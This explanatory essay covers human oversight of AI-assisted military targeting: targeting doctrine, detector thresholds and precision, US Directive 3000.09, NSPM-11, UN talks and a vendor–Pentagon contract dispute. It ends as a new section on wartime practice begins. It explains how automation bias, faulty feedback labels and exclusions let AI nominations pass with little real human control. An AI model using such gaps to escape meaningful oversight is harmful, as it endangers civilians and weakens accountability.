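# Human oversight of AI-assisted targeting and the feedback that changes military AI

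## How targets are chosen and how an AI model is updated

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, matching a weapon or other means to it, and checking afterwards what the attack did. Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) software for parts of this work, such as identifying vehicles in drone footage, ranking buildings by their likely military use, or proposing individual people as targets. Most of these forces say that a human still decides whether to strike. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) links policymakers' recent interest in such software to its reported use in Gaza and Ukraine.

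Human oversight of AI-assisted targeting involves two processes. Staff officers run a targeting cycle, which turns a commander's aims into strikes, and engineers run an update cycle, which uses reports about a model's performance to change the model. The cycles overlap because an officer's decision about one strike can also serve as data for the engineers. If an officer rejects a proposed target, and someone records the rejection and passes it to the engineers, the software may later propose different targets.

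### From objective to strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine for operations that combine several services, gives a detailed public account of the targeting cycle. It divides the cycle into six phases, which staffs may run in parallel or revisit. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) instead condenses several national doctrines into four phases. The United States entered a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, because NATO defines "target" more broadly than the United States does.

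Deliberate targeting is planned in advance, normally for operations 72 to 96 hours away, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*. The joint force commander, the officer in charge of the whole operation, begins the process by setting the objectives, the priorities and the criteria for identifying a target, and by naming anyone else who may validate or approve targets.

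In the next step, target development, analysts treat the adversary as a set of systems, such as an air defence network, then narrow their focus to single radar sites and the most important parts of each site. Each proposed target has an electronic folder for intelligence, operational and legal information. Once the folder meets the command's standard, the target goes on a list of candidates.

Two checks follow, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies check whether the folder identifies the object correctly, and point out risks. Vetting is optional, and the commander asks for it when the danger of mistaking the object is high or when civilians may also be using it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies and leave too little attention for the riskiest cases. The commander keeps the authority to strike even if the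 agencies express doubt. In validation, a board or similar body checks that attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when troops may use force). Targets that pass go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if limits apply. A separate no-strike list holds protected places such as hospitals and schools.

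Staff then match weapons to targets, and trained and certified people normally estimate collateral damage, meaning the likely harm to civilians and civilian property. Under the doctrine, this estimate cannot be the only basis for a decision. If staff expect the harm to exceed the theatre's limits, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

The commander, or a delegate, then approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list of targets, which units use to plan their missions. The Air Force expects units to check the information they receive, including the coordinates and fuse settings. During the operation, staff and crews must still confirm the target's identity and location, and consider whether striking it still serves the objectives. The assessment after the strike has four products: a battle damage assessment (an estimate of what the weapon hit and with what effect), an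 assessment of how well the munitions worked, an assessment of collateral damage, and a recommendation on whether to attack again.

Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. Its steps are find, fix (establish the exact location and identity), track, target, engage and assess. The single step called "target" includes validation, the collateral damage estimate and the decision to engage, which deliberate targeting spreads over days and several offices. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same rigour as in deliberate targeting but accept less detail. A target is ready when there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. An aircraft with both sensors and weapons may carry out every step from find to engage by itself, with a much shorter approval process. People still make the decisions, but they have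 less information and less time to review it, which is also why fast software appeals most in dynamic targeting.

### Where AI enters, and where a person decides

A decision support system is software that proposes, ranks or describes targets or courses of action for a person who decides. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date such systems to the 1970s, when they ran on elaborate decision trees that experts wrote by hand; developers now train them on data. Their example is MetaConstellation, a product of the American company Palantir. It gathers feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media. Vision models detect and track vehicles and structures in the images, while language models search the text for names, places and intentions. Palantir claims that users can set rules that trigger an alert, and can question the system in ordinary English.

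Software of this kind can be used at almost any stage of the targeting cycle. The table lists possible uses alongside the decisions that American doctrine assigns to people and the reactions that could serve as feedback. The uses are illustrative and do not necessarily describe any particular army's practice.

| Phase | What software might do | Who decides | What could come back as feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
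| Objectives | Forecast enemy movements | Joint force commander | Changed priorities or criteria |
| Target development | Detect objects, rank them, nominate targets | Analysts build the folder; a board validates | Analysts' corrections, agencies' doubts, lawyers' objections |
| Capabilities analysis | Suggest weapons, estimate damage | Certified staff make the estimate | Revised estimates |
| Approval | Sort the list, draft the briefing | Joint force commander or delegate | Approvals, rejections, amendments |
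| Execution | Track the target, help to identify it | Commander or delegate with authority to engage | Operators' reports, wrong coordinates, aborted strikes |
| Assessment | Compare images from before and after | Assessment staff; a commander orders any new attack | Damage reports, reports of civilian harm |

Blanchard and Bruun confine autonomous weapons to one part of this cycle, the execution of the mission, whereas decision support is used in several phases. The US definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2012 version said "human operator", but the omission changes little because the newer version defines an operator as a person.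 The definition does not require AI. Blanchard and Bruun mention that landmines sometimes count as autonomous weapons, although the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that contains the US definition, excludes mines.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the example of certain "fire and forget" missiles, where a person picks the target and the missile finds its own way to it. This is control in the loop, because nothing is struck until a person has chosen it. Under control on the loop, the system proceeds unless a person stops it. The Department of Defense's directive describes this kind of control for the local defence of crewed ships and military installations, where incoming missiles may arrive too quickly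 or in too great a number for an operator to approve each interception. The Congressional Research Service separates these supervised weapons from autonomous ones, but the US definition, which is the better guide, counts them as a kind of autonomous weapon.

The same vocabulary applies to decision support. An officer is in the loop if a nomination (a target that the system proposes for human review) waits on a screen until the officer approves it. If the software instead sent coordinates to a missile battery unless the officer objected within thirty seconds, the officer would be on the loop, and it would be hard to still call the system decision support. Blanchard and Bruun accept that the categories blur in practice, depending on how a force deploys the system. They also point out that errors lead to harm differently in autonomous weapons than in decision support. An autonomous weapon that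 misidentifies an object can attack at once, while a decision support system's mistake causes harm only if a person acts on it. How much protection that gives depends on how many mistakes reach the person and how many the person catches.

### Scores, thresholds, labels and retraining

To build a detector that finds missile launchers in aerial photographs, developers start with thousands of images in which people have labelled each object, for example as a launcher, lorry or crane. During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match these labels as closely as possible. The labels are only what people recorded, so if those people mistook cranes for launchers, a well-trained detector will too.

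The detector gives each new object a score, such as 0.83. A high score means that the object resembles the labelled launchers. A score of 0.83 can be read as an 83% chance of a launcher only if someone has checked the scores against real outcomes and found that they match. Someone also sets a threshold, and every object that scores above it is nominated and goes to a reviewer. A lower threshold catches more of the real launchers but also sends through more lorries. Because every threshold trades missed targets against mistaken ones, the choice belongs as much to the commander as to the engineer.

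Precision is the share of nominations that are lawful military targets of the kind sought. One can also calculate it for the targets that a person has approved. Precision differs from the detection rate, which is the share of real targets that the system finds, and a system can score very well on one and badly on the other.

The easiest response to feedback is to move the threshold or edit a rule, which leaves the model unchanged. To retrain the model, engineers add new or corrected examples, such as the photographs in which the detector had found a launcher but analysts found a crane, and fit it again. Wood and colleagues list the possibility of retraining in a changing environment as one of the attractions of AI-based decision support. But retraining changes the model's outputs broadly, including for objects nobody had complained about. Testers therefore repeat their earlier tests after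 a change to see whether anything that used to work has got worse, which engineers call regression testing. The Congressional Research Service reports that US policy requires weapon systems to be tested again when machine learning changes how they operate.

### Ten thousand objects

A hypothetical example shows the problem facing someone reviewing nominations. A detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 200 are real targets. It flags 90% of the real targets and 5% of the other objects.

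The detector finds 180 of the 200 real targets (90%) and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800 objects (5%). The reviewer therefore receives 670 nominations, of which 180 are correct, so the precision is 180 divided by 670, or about 27%.

Yet the detector is 94.9% accurate by the usual measure. It classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 objects correctly, flagging 180 real targets and leaving 9,310 other objects alone. A program that never flagged anything would be more accurate, at 98%. When targets are rare, accuracy mostly reflects how often a program is right about objects that are not targets.

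The general formula is

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (the share of objects that are real targets), d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. Here b is 0.02, d is 0.9 and f is 0.05. The base rate is a fact about the place where the detector is looking, and nobody can improve it by writing better software. The next table keeps the detector the same and changes only the number of real targets.

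| Real targets among 10,000 objects | Right nominations | Wrong nominations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| 200 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

A vendor who tests the detector on images in which half the objects are targets can truthfully report a precision of 95%. The same detector will have a precision of only 27% in a district where one object in fifty is a target. Interpreting a precision figure for a targeting system therefore requires knowing where the test images came from and how common targets were among them.

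Reducing false alarms would improve precision more here than raising the detection rate. A perfect detection rate would raise precision to only 29% if the false alarm rate stayed the same, while halving the false alarm rate instead would raise it to 42%. For even half of the nominations to be correct, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 1.8%. Analysts can also improve precision by narrowing the search to a few suspicious sites before the detector runs, which raises the base rate.

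The reviewer's job is to remove the 490 wrong nominations. A reviewer who caught nine in ten of them and never rejected a real target would still approve 229 objects, of which 49, more than one in five, would be wrong. This reviewer would also have to reject about two out of three nominations, all day, from a machine whose makers advertise it as 95% accurate. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, is a reason to doubt that people would keep this up.

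### Who can correct the system

Testers and vendors give feedback before a system enters service and each time it changes. Once it is in use, analysts, lawyers, commanders and operators give feedback at the steps listed in the first table. After a strike, feedback can also come from investigators and from civilians who lived nearby, who may know better than anyone what the targeted building was.

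The most regular source of feedback is the assessment phase, but it may not show whether a target was correctly identified. Battle damage assessment, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it, measures the physical and functional effects of an attack. If an analyst mistakes a grain store for an arms depot and the attack destroys it, the physical damage report will record a success. The functional assessment may expose the mistake if the enemy's supply of arms continues as before, but such effects can take weeks or months to appear. Unless someone checks what the building was, the label stays wrong, and an engineer who retrains the model on that label will teach it to classify grain stores as arms depots.

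Reviewers also never see the 20 real targets that the detector missed, so they cannot correct those omissions. If engineers receive feedback only on nominations, they learn about false alarms but almost nothing about misses.

### What outsiders can see

Research on AI-assisted targeting draws on several kinds of evidence, and secrecy limits each in a different way. It limits official texts least, because general doctrine and policy are public, though working procedures often are not. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the American services' shared manual for fast strikes, has restricted distribution, and only holders of a military access card can open some of the manuals that the Air Force cites in its public doctrine. Official silence can also extend beyond procedures. The Congressional Research Service observes that senior defence officials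 have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

Reports of wartime use depend on unnamed insiders and statements by the armed forces concerned. When these conflict, outsiders rarely get the target lists that could settle the disagreement. Programme records, such as budgets, contracts and company announcements, show what a government bought and what the seller promised, but much less about how well it worked. Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny, and admit that their own account of the more secret systems rests partly on "educated guesswork".

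Experiments and surveys are open to inspection, but the participants usually work with invented targets and mock-up software and may behave differently in a war. Engineering practice is well documented for civilian software, but the test record of a particular targeting model rarely becomes public. Anyone can check the algebra of a mathematical model, but not the real values of its inputs, which is why the 2%, 90% and 5% above had to be invented. Investigations of wrongful strikes come closest to showing a whole chain of error, from the first identification to the explosion. They cover only the strikes that somebody decided to investigate, and the public versions often have passages blacked out.

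## What directives, doctrine and law require of the human operator

The law of war applies to an officer who approves a strike, whether an analyst or a program proposed the target. Parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions to protect civilians, as A News explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, of 1977, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target. The United States and Israel never ratified the protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions.

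These rules identify who is responsible but don't specify how long that person must spend on a target, what the screen must show, or whether one approval can cover fifty targets. Armed forces answer such questions, if at all, in their own policies. The American policy is among the most detailed available to the public.

### The judgment clause in Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then the Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first edition of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Department of Defense replaced it in January 2023. The new edition's central clause requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. The clause applies to the people who design and buy the weapon, so a commander who uses poor judgment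 has not broken it, though he may have broken others.

The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the American mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness as deliberate in 2016, because the right level of judgment depends on where the weapon operates, what it is for, how much time there is and how it might fail.

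Judgment in this sense can come well before a shot. Suppose a ship's captain switches on a gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles. She has confined the gun to one sector, checked that no airliner will cross it, and set a time for switching the gun off. She does not approve individual shots, but she has exercised a good deal of judgment over all of them. An analyst who approves a strike on a building he has barely looked at controls the strike but exercises almost no judgment.

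The American standard allows the captain's way of working. The directive does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each target. It sets out a procedure for approving weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention, so the department has not banned them. However, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

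### What commanders and operators must do

A separate clause requires the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. "Appropriate" is as vague here as in the design clause, but the rules of engagement can be quite specific about who may fire at what. Combatant commanders, who lead American forces in a region or for a particular function, must also use each weapon in line with its design, testing, operator training and approval.

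The military departments must certify that operators are trained in what the system can do, its doctrine and the procedures for using it. They must review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to fool it.

The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by clearly separating their actions from the system's. It must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Developers must use technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can inspect, audit and explain, but these people may be engineers who never see the operator's screen.

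A screen could meet all three requirements and still give the operator very little basis for deciding whether to trust what it shows. The hypothetical detector described earlier had a precision of only 27%, but the interface clause does not require a developer to display that figure, the score behind a nomination or the threshold the nomination passed. Operators might learn about error rates in training, but the directive does not require that training to cover the error rate for the district where they are working.

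### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve development. For fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to non-targets, that a legal review is complete, and that someone will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, data and use.

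The department exempts four groups of weapons from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend installations with personnel or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

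These weapons are exempt only from the senior review, and the judgment clause and the operator's duties still apply. The exemptions for supervised weapons cover only "materiel targets", meaning equipment, so a supervised weapon that selects people as targets would need approval from all the senior officials.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, so it matters what counts as a target the operator has "selected". An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and leave the weapon to attack its members. Just Security considers it uncertain whether "any armoured vehicle" would qualify, but the directive's glossary excludes both general classes of targets and specific types, such as one model of tank. Just Security also describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft found twenty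 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered to hide by the time the swarm arrives. The directive is unclear on whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one.

A weapon's category can also depend on its crew's instructions. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly carry out the whole mission on its own. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. A change in standing orders could turn such a drone into an autonomous weapon. Under the directive, commanders need new approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions.

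In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review and its detailed checks. The waiver can excuse the officials from verifying that a weapon allows appropriate human judgment, but it does not remove the requirement that the weapon do so or the duty to follow the law of war.

Outsiders are unlikely to find out how often any of this happens. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop for its article *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The directive sets out a route to approval but does not show who has used it, so Just Security goes further than the wording allows when it infers that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Members of Congress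 may learn more, since the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* amended an earlier reporting law under a heading about notification of waivers of the directive.

### Software that only proposes targets

The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", which excludes most decision-support software. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that find possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank those already selected, so the directive covers targeting software inside a missile launcher. It probably does not cover a program at headquarters that ranks buildings and sends the list to a targeting board, even if a missile hits the first building on the list an hour later.

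The directive leaves some room for argument because it borrows its definition of "weapon system" from the department's dictionary, and a lawyer could claim that the program and the launcher form one system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes settling the matter by treating the AI-enabled "kill chain", the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security notes that it is also unclear where AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks in several steps) would fall in the directive's categories. Scale AI, an American company, has promoted "agentic warfare", in which such agents would draw up courses of action for commanders.

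The directive sets rules for the interface, testing and crew training of a supervised gun that shoots down drones. Oddly, because of the exclusion, it may set none for a program that nominates hundreds of people for attack, on the theory that a person decides whether to act on the nominations.

Other American policies do apply to such software. In 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI, under which personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for AI's development and use. A 2021 memorandum added six tenets on responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The memorandum's weakness, according to Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, is that it is not a department instruction. She added that the department has signalled that staff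 should implement it (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

Czyz's team surveyed ten officials, each responsible for one AI project, and published the results in October 2026. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically. Four officials reported that their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Six had identified risks in operational use. The survey cannot establish a rate of non-compliance because it covered only ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and the officials were describing their own work. It does show that officials can be unsure whether anyone will carry out a text that sounds mandatory.

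The division that helps to teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. As of April, 29 of the 64 actions in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete, according to UA.News' *GAO*, a summary of reporting by Defense News, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet between the end of 2024 and August 2025. Directive 3000.09 requires weapon developers to act consistently with that plan, so part of the directive depends on work that the department has not finished.

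### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). It gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the Secretary of Defense, until 3 September, 90 days later, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. No new edition appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. Some of the requirements may stay secret, because the president also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum.

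NSPM-11 contains no rule on who must approve a strike. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Having a person on the loop could satisfy that definition, and so perhaps could having someone read the results the next day. The memorandum also holds commanders "responsible and accountable", but the obligations in that paragraph concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties, not targeting. The update to the directive must respect "the chain of command and operational authorities", which seems to concern commanders' authority more than a fixed level of human involvement.

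The last public edition of the joint targeting doctrine is the one the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in 2018. The military has revised it twice since, in September 2024 and April 2026. Bloomberg reviewed the April text, which is unclassified but unpublished, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report in June.

A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts present "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used for weapons, this is a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The chapter also suggests that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". These sentences forecast a change but do not authorise it. Still, staff officers learn their procedures from doctrine, and developers use it to anticipate what the military will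 want to buy.

The same publication warns that the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It also says that AI-enhanced decisions call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them. An appendix on earlier attempts at automation reminds readers that automation does not replace human thinking. Whatever tool they use, commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of operations in their area and for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The revision also adds material on reducing civilian harm. It appeared a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, though Bloomberg could not establish a connection.

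When Bloomberg asked about the new chapter, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This promise is firmer than anything in Directive 3000.09, but it was made to a journalist, so the department can drop it without amending any document. The statement also does not define "critical".

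Congress could turn such a promise into law through the yearly defence bill. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 in early June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). As of 17 November, the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Any provisions on human control were therefore still proposals and did not bind operators. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the next one convenes on 3 January 2027 with new majorities in both chambers.

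The negotiators also had to settle who will run autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The Senate committee's bill provides for a similar command with its own budget line and authority over operational testing, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. An organisation that both promotes a class of weapon and tests it would have a conflict of interest. In early December the idea's prospects in Congress looked doubtful, judging by Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

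The table compares the American texts with the law of war. It has an entry on departures because joint doctrine normally includes a notice that commanders should follow it unless exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise.

| Text | Who must decide or act | On what | With what information | Waiver and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Those who plan or decide on an attack | Whether the target is military, the likely civilian harm, the precautions | Whatever they can feasibly obtain | No commander can waive it; states discipline or prosecute offenders |
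| Directive 3000.09: design | Military departments and developers | Whether the weapon leaves room for appropriate judgment | Tests and training trials | Outside the urgent-need waiver; the text names no penalty |
| Directive 3000.09: use | People who authorise, direct or operate the weapon | Each use of the weapon | Training, and an interface that shows system status | Outside the waiver; enforcement through the chain of command |
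| Directive 3000.09: senior review | Three senior officials, twice | Development, then fielding | Test results, legal review, monitoring plans | The Deputy Secretary can waive it in urgent need |
| Joint targeting publication (April 2026) | Commanders | Priorities, effects and timing | AI output under human oversight | Commanders may depart from doctrine in exceptional circumstances |
| Responsible AI memorandum (2021) | Teams that build or buy AI tools | Oversight, verification, monitoring | Monitoring data, where someone collects them | Not an instruction |
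| NSPM-11 | Secretary of War and agency heads | New policies and contract terms | Testing and evaluation | Outsiders cannot enforce it in court |

The fourth column is the weakest part of the system because the texts repeatedly assign responsibility to commanders and operators but specify very little about what they must know when they decide.

### Other governments and the UN talks

Several American allies have adopted similar standards. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and accepted that this could mean limits set in advance instead of live supervision. NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits members to clear human responsibility and to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase also used in the American ethical principles. In 2019 Australia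 described to UN experts a "system of control" that does not rely on a single approval but on a series of checks, from design and legal review through training to the orders for a particular operation.

China supports a narrow ban. Its 2022 working paper described unacceptable weapons by a combination of features, including the absence of human control throughout the task and no way to stop the weapon once it has started. If the ban covers only weapons with all the features, an off switch would be enough to make a weapon acceptable. Israel has long held in the UN talks that existing law is adequate.

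Those talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2013. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

The Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026. Government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters, around 100 countries favoured binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

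The compromise gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution, approved a month earlier, in which 163 states had called for negotiations. The resolution shows wide support, but under a consensus rule a single state can still block an agreement.

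Even a strong treaty might not cover the software that nominates targets for human approval. The talks concern weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. An officer who approves each nomination in a few seconds would, at least formally, intervene in both selection and engagement, so the resulting strikes would fall outside the talks, just as the software falls outside Directive 3000.09.

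### Judgment, control or command

The dispute over wording is partly about when a person has to think. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Many states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", under which a person must understand the use of force, be able to influence it and answer for it. A smaller group of writers prefers "meaningful human command". All three phrases are vague, and Just Security complains that people use such terms interchangeably, but there is a serious argument for each.

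The case for "appropriate judgment" starts from the variety of weapons. A ship's crew under attack by thirty missiles cannot usefully approve each interception, and requiring them to try would get sailors killed without protecting civilians. A strike on a house in a city may kill the neighbours, and there may be hours to check the target. One fixed level of control would be too strict for the ship or too lax for the house. The phrase also emphasizes the quality of the decision, which requiring a person to click "approve" does not guarantee.

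The main weakness of the directive's standard is that the armed force decides for itself what is appropriate. If an outsider objects that ten seconds per target is too little, the force can reply that ten seconds was appropriate in the circumstances. The directive contains no figure or test to settle the disagreement, so the standard is very hard to break.

Supporters of meaningful human control argue that the law requires someone to judge whether a particular attack, at its place and time, will cause too much civilian harm. A News points out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. The ICRC argues that this unpredictability makes it difficult to comply with the rules that protect civilians. On this view, human control connects a person's legal judgment to the strike. Sham approval also fails this standard, because a reviewer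 who cannot understand a target nomination, or has no time to reject it, lacks meaningful control despite being in the loop.

Critics usually object that "meaningful" is no clearer than "appropriate", and that a strict reading would outlaw defensive systems that navies have relied on for decades. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, partly answers this by proposing to prohibit only weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. This would leave some room for a gun that shoots down missiles. Campaigners still have to say how well an operator must understand a weapon to control it meaningfully, since few pilots understand a guided missile's software but they are still considered to control the missile.

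*Meaningful Human Command* (2023), by the Australian researcher Kate Devitt, argues that a commander could exercise command through an "advance control directive". This would set out what an autonomous system may do when events move too fast for a person, or too slowly to hold a person's attention. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient decides, with time to reflect, what doctors may do when she can no longer answer. Commanders have always worked somewhat like this, giving a patrol its objective and limits without approving every shot. The approach also suits a battlefield where jamming cuts the radio link, and it leaves a written order for investigators to compare with what happened.

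Soldiers on patrol can notice when an order no longer fits the situation, such as when the lorry they were told to attack is full of children. They also have a duty to refuse a plainly unlawful command. Software will do these things only to the extent that someone has foreseen the case and built a reliable way to detect it. In an example from Just Security, a commander made a sound decision to attack a tank formation, but the tanks had scattered by the time the drones arrived.

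The choice of standard matters for decision support too. Suppose an officer has a few seconds to review each of the 670 nominations from the detector with 27% precision. Under the American standard, Directive 3000.09 may not apply. Under meaningful human control, the arrangement fails because the officer can't tell right nominations from wrong ones in that time. Under meaningful human command, the result depends on whether the commander knew the precision when she accepted the threshold, limited the search to a suitable area and provided enough reviewers. Asking what the commander knew and did is the most useful way to find out what went wrong, because the officer controls neither the threshold nor the time allowed. But it shouldn't replace asking what the officer could see, because a well-informed order doesn't protect a family in a wrongly identified house if nobody below the commander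 has time to notice the error.

### Anthropic and the requirement by contract

In early 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, tried to set a requirement for human control through its terms of sale. It supplied its tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, and the military used them in operations against Iran. According to NDTV, the company insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed any lawful use. The dispute became public in February. After talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court.

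Anthropic's position was stricter than Directive 3000.09. Requiring a human to make the final decision puts a human in the loop, which the directive does not require. The phrase "fully autonomous weapons" would have caused trouble by itself, because the directive does not use it. The American definition of an autonomous weapon includes one that fires unless its supervisor objects, but a supplier and a general could sign a contract containing the phrase and disagree about whether it covers such a weapon.

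There is a good argument for letting a vendor set such terms. The developer knows how its model fails, often better than the customer does. Where the directive does not cover decision support, a contract may be the only binding text that requires human approval and that the Pentagon cannot rewrite alone. It is also normal business caution to refuse to sell a product for uses where it is unreliable.

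The Pentagon also has a good argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can summon a general, but neither has much control over a company's acceptable-use policy. A military that depends on software also needs to know that the supplier will not switch it off during a battle because they disagree about what a clause means. A vendor cannot easily check that the military is following the agreed terms either, because classified networks hide the relevant use from most of the vendor's staff.

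NSPM-11, signed four months after the dispute broke out, adopted the government's position. It directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, for reasons such as operational needs, and must report each one to the president's advisers on national security and technology.

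The order leaves companies free to decline a sale but makes it much harder for them to sell and then police how the buyer uses the product. A vendor that wants a human to approve every strike would have to persuade the Pentagon to write that rule into its own policy, the directive whose replacement was due in September.

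## How officers approve AI-proposed targets in war

The written rules do not specify how closely an officer must check a proposed target. Most of what is publicly known about practice comes from Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

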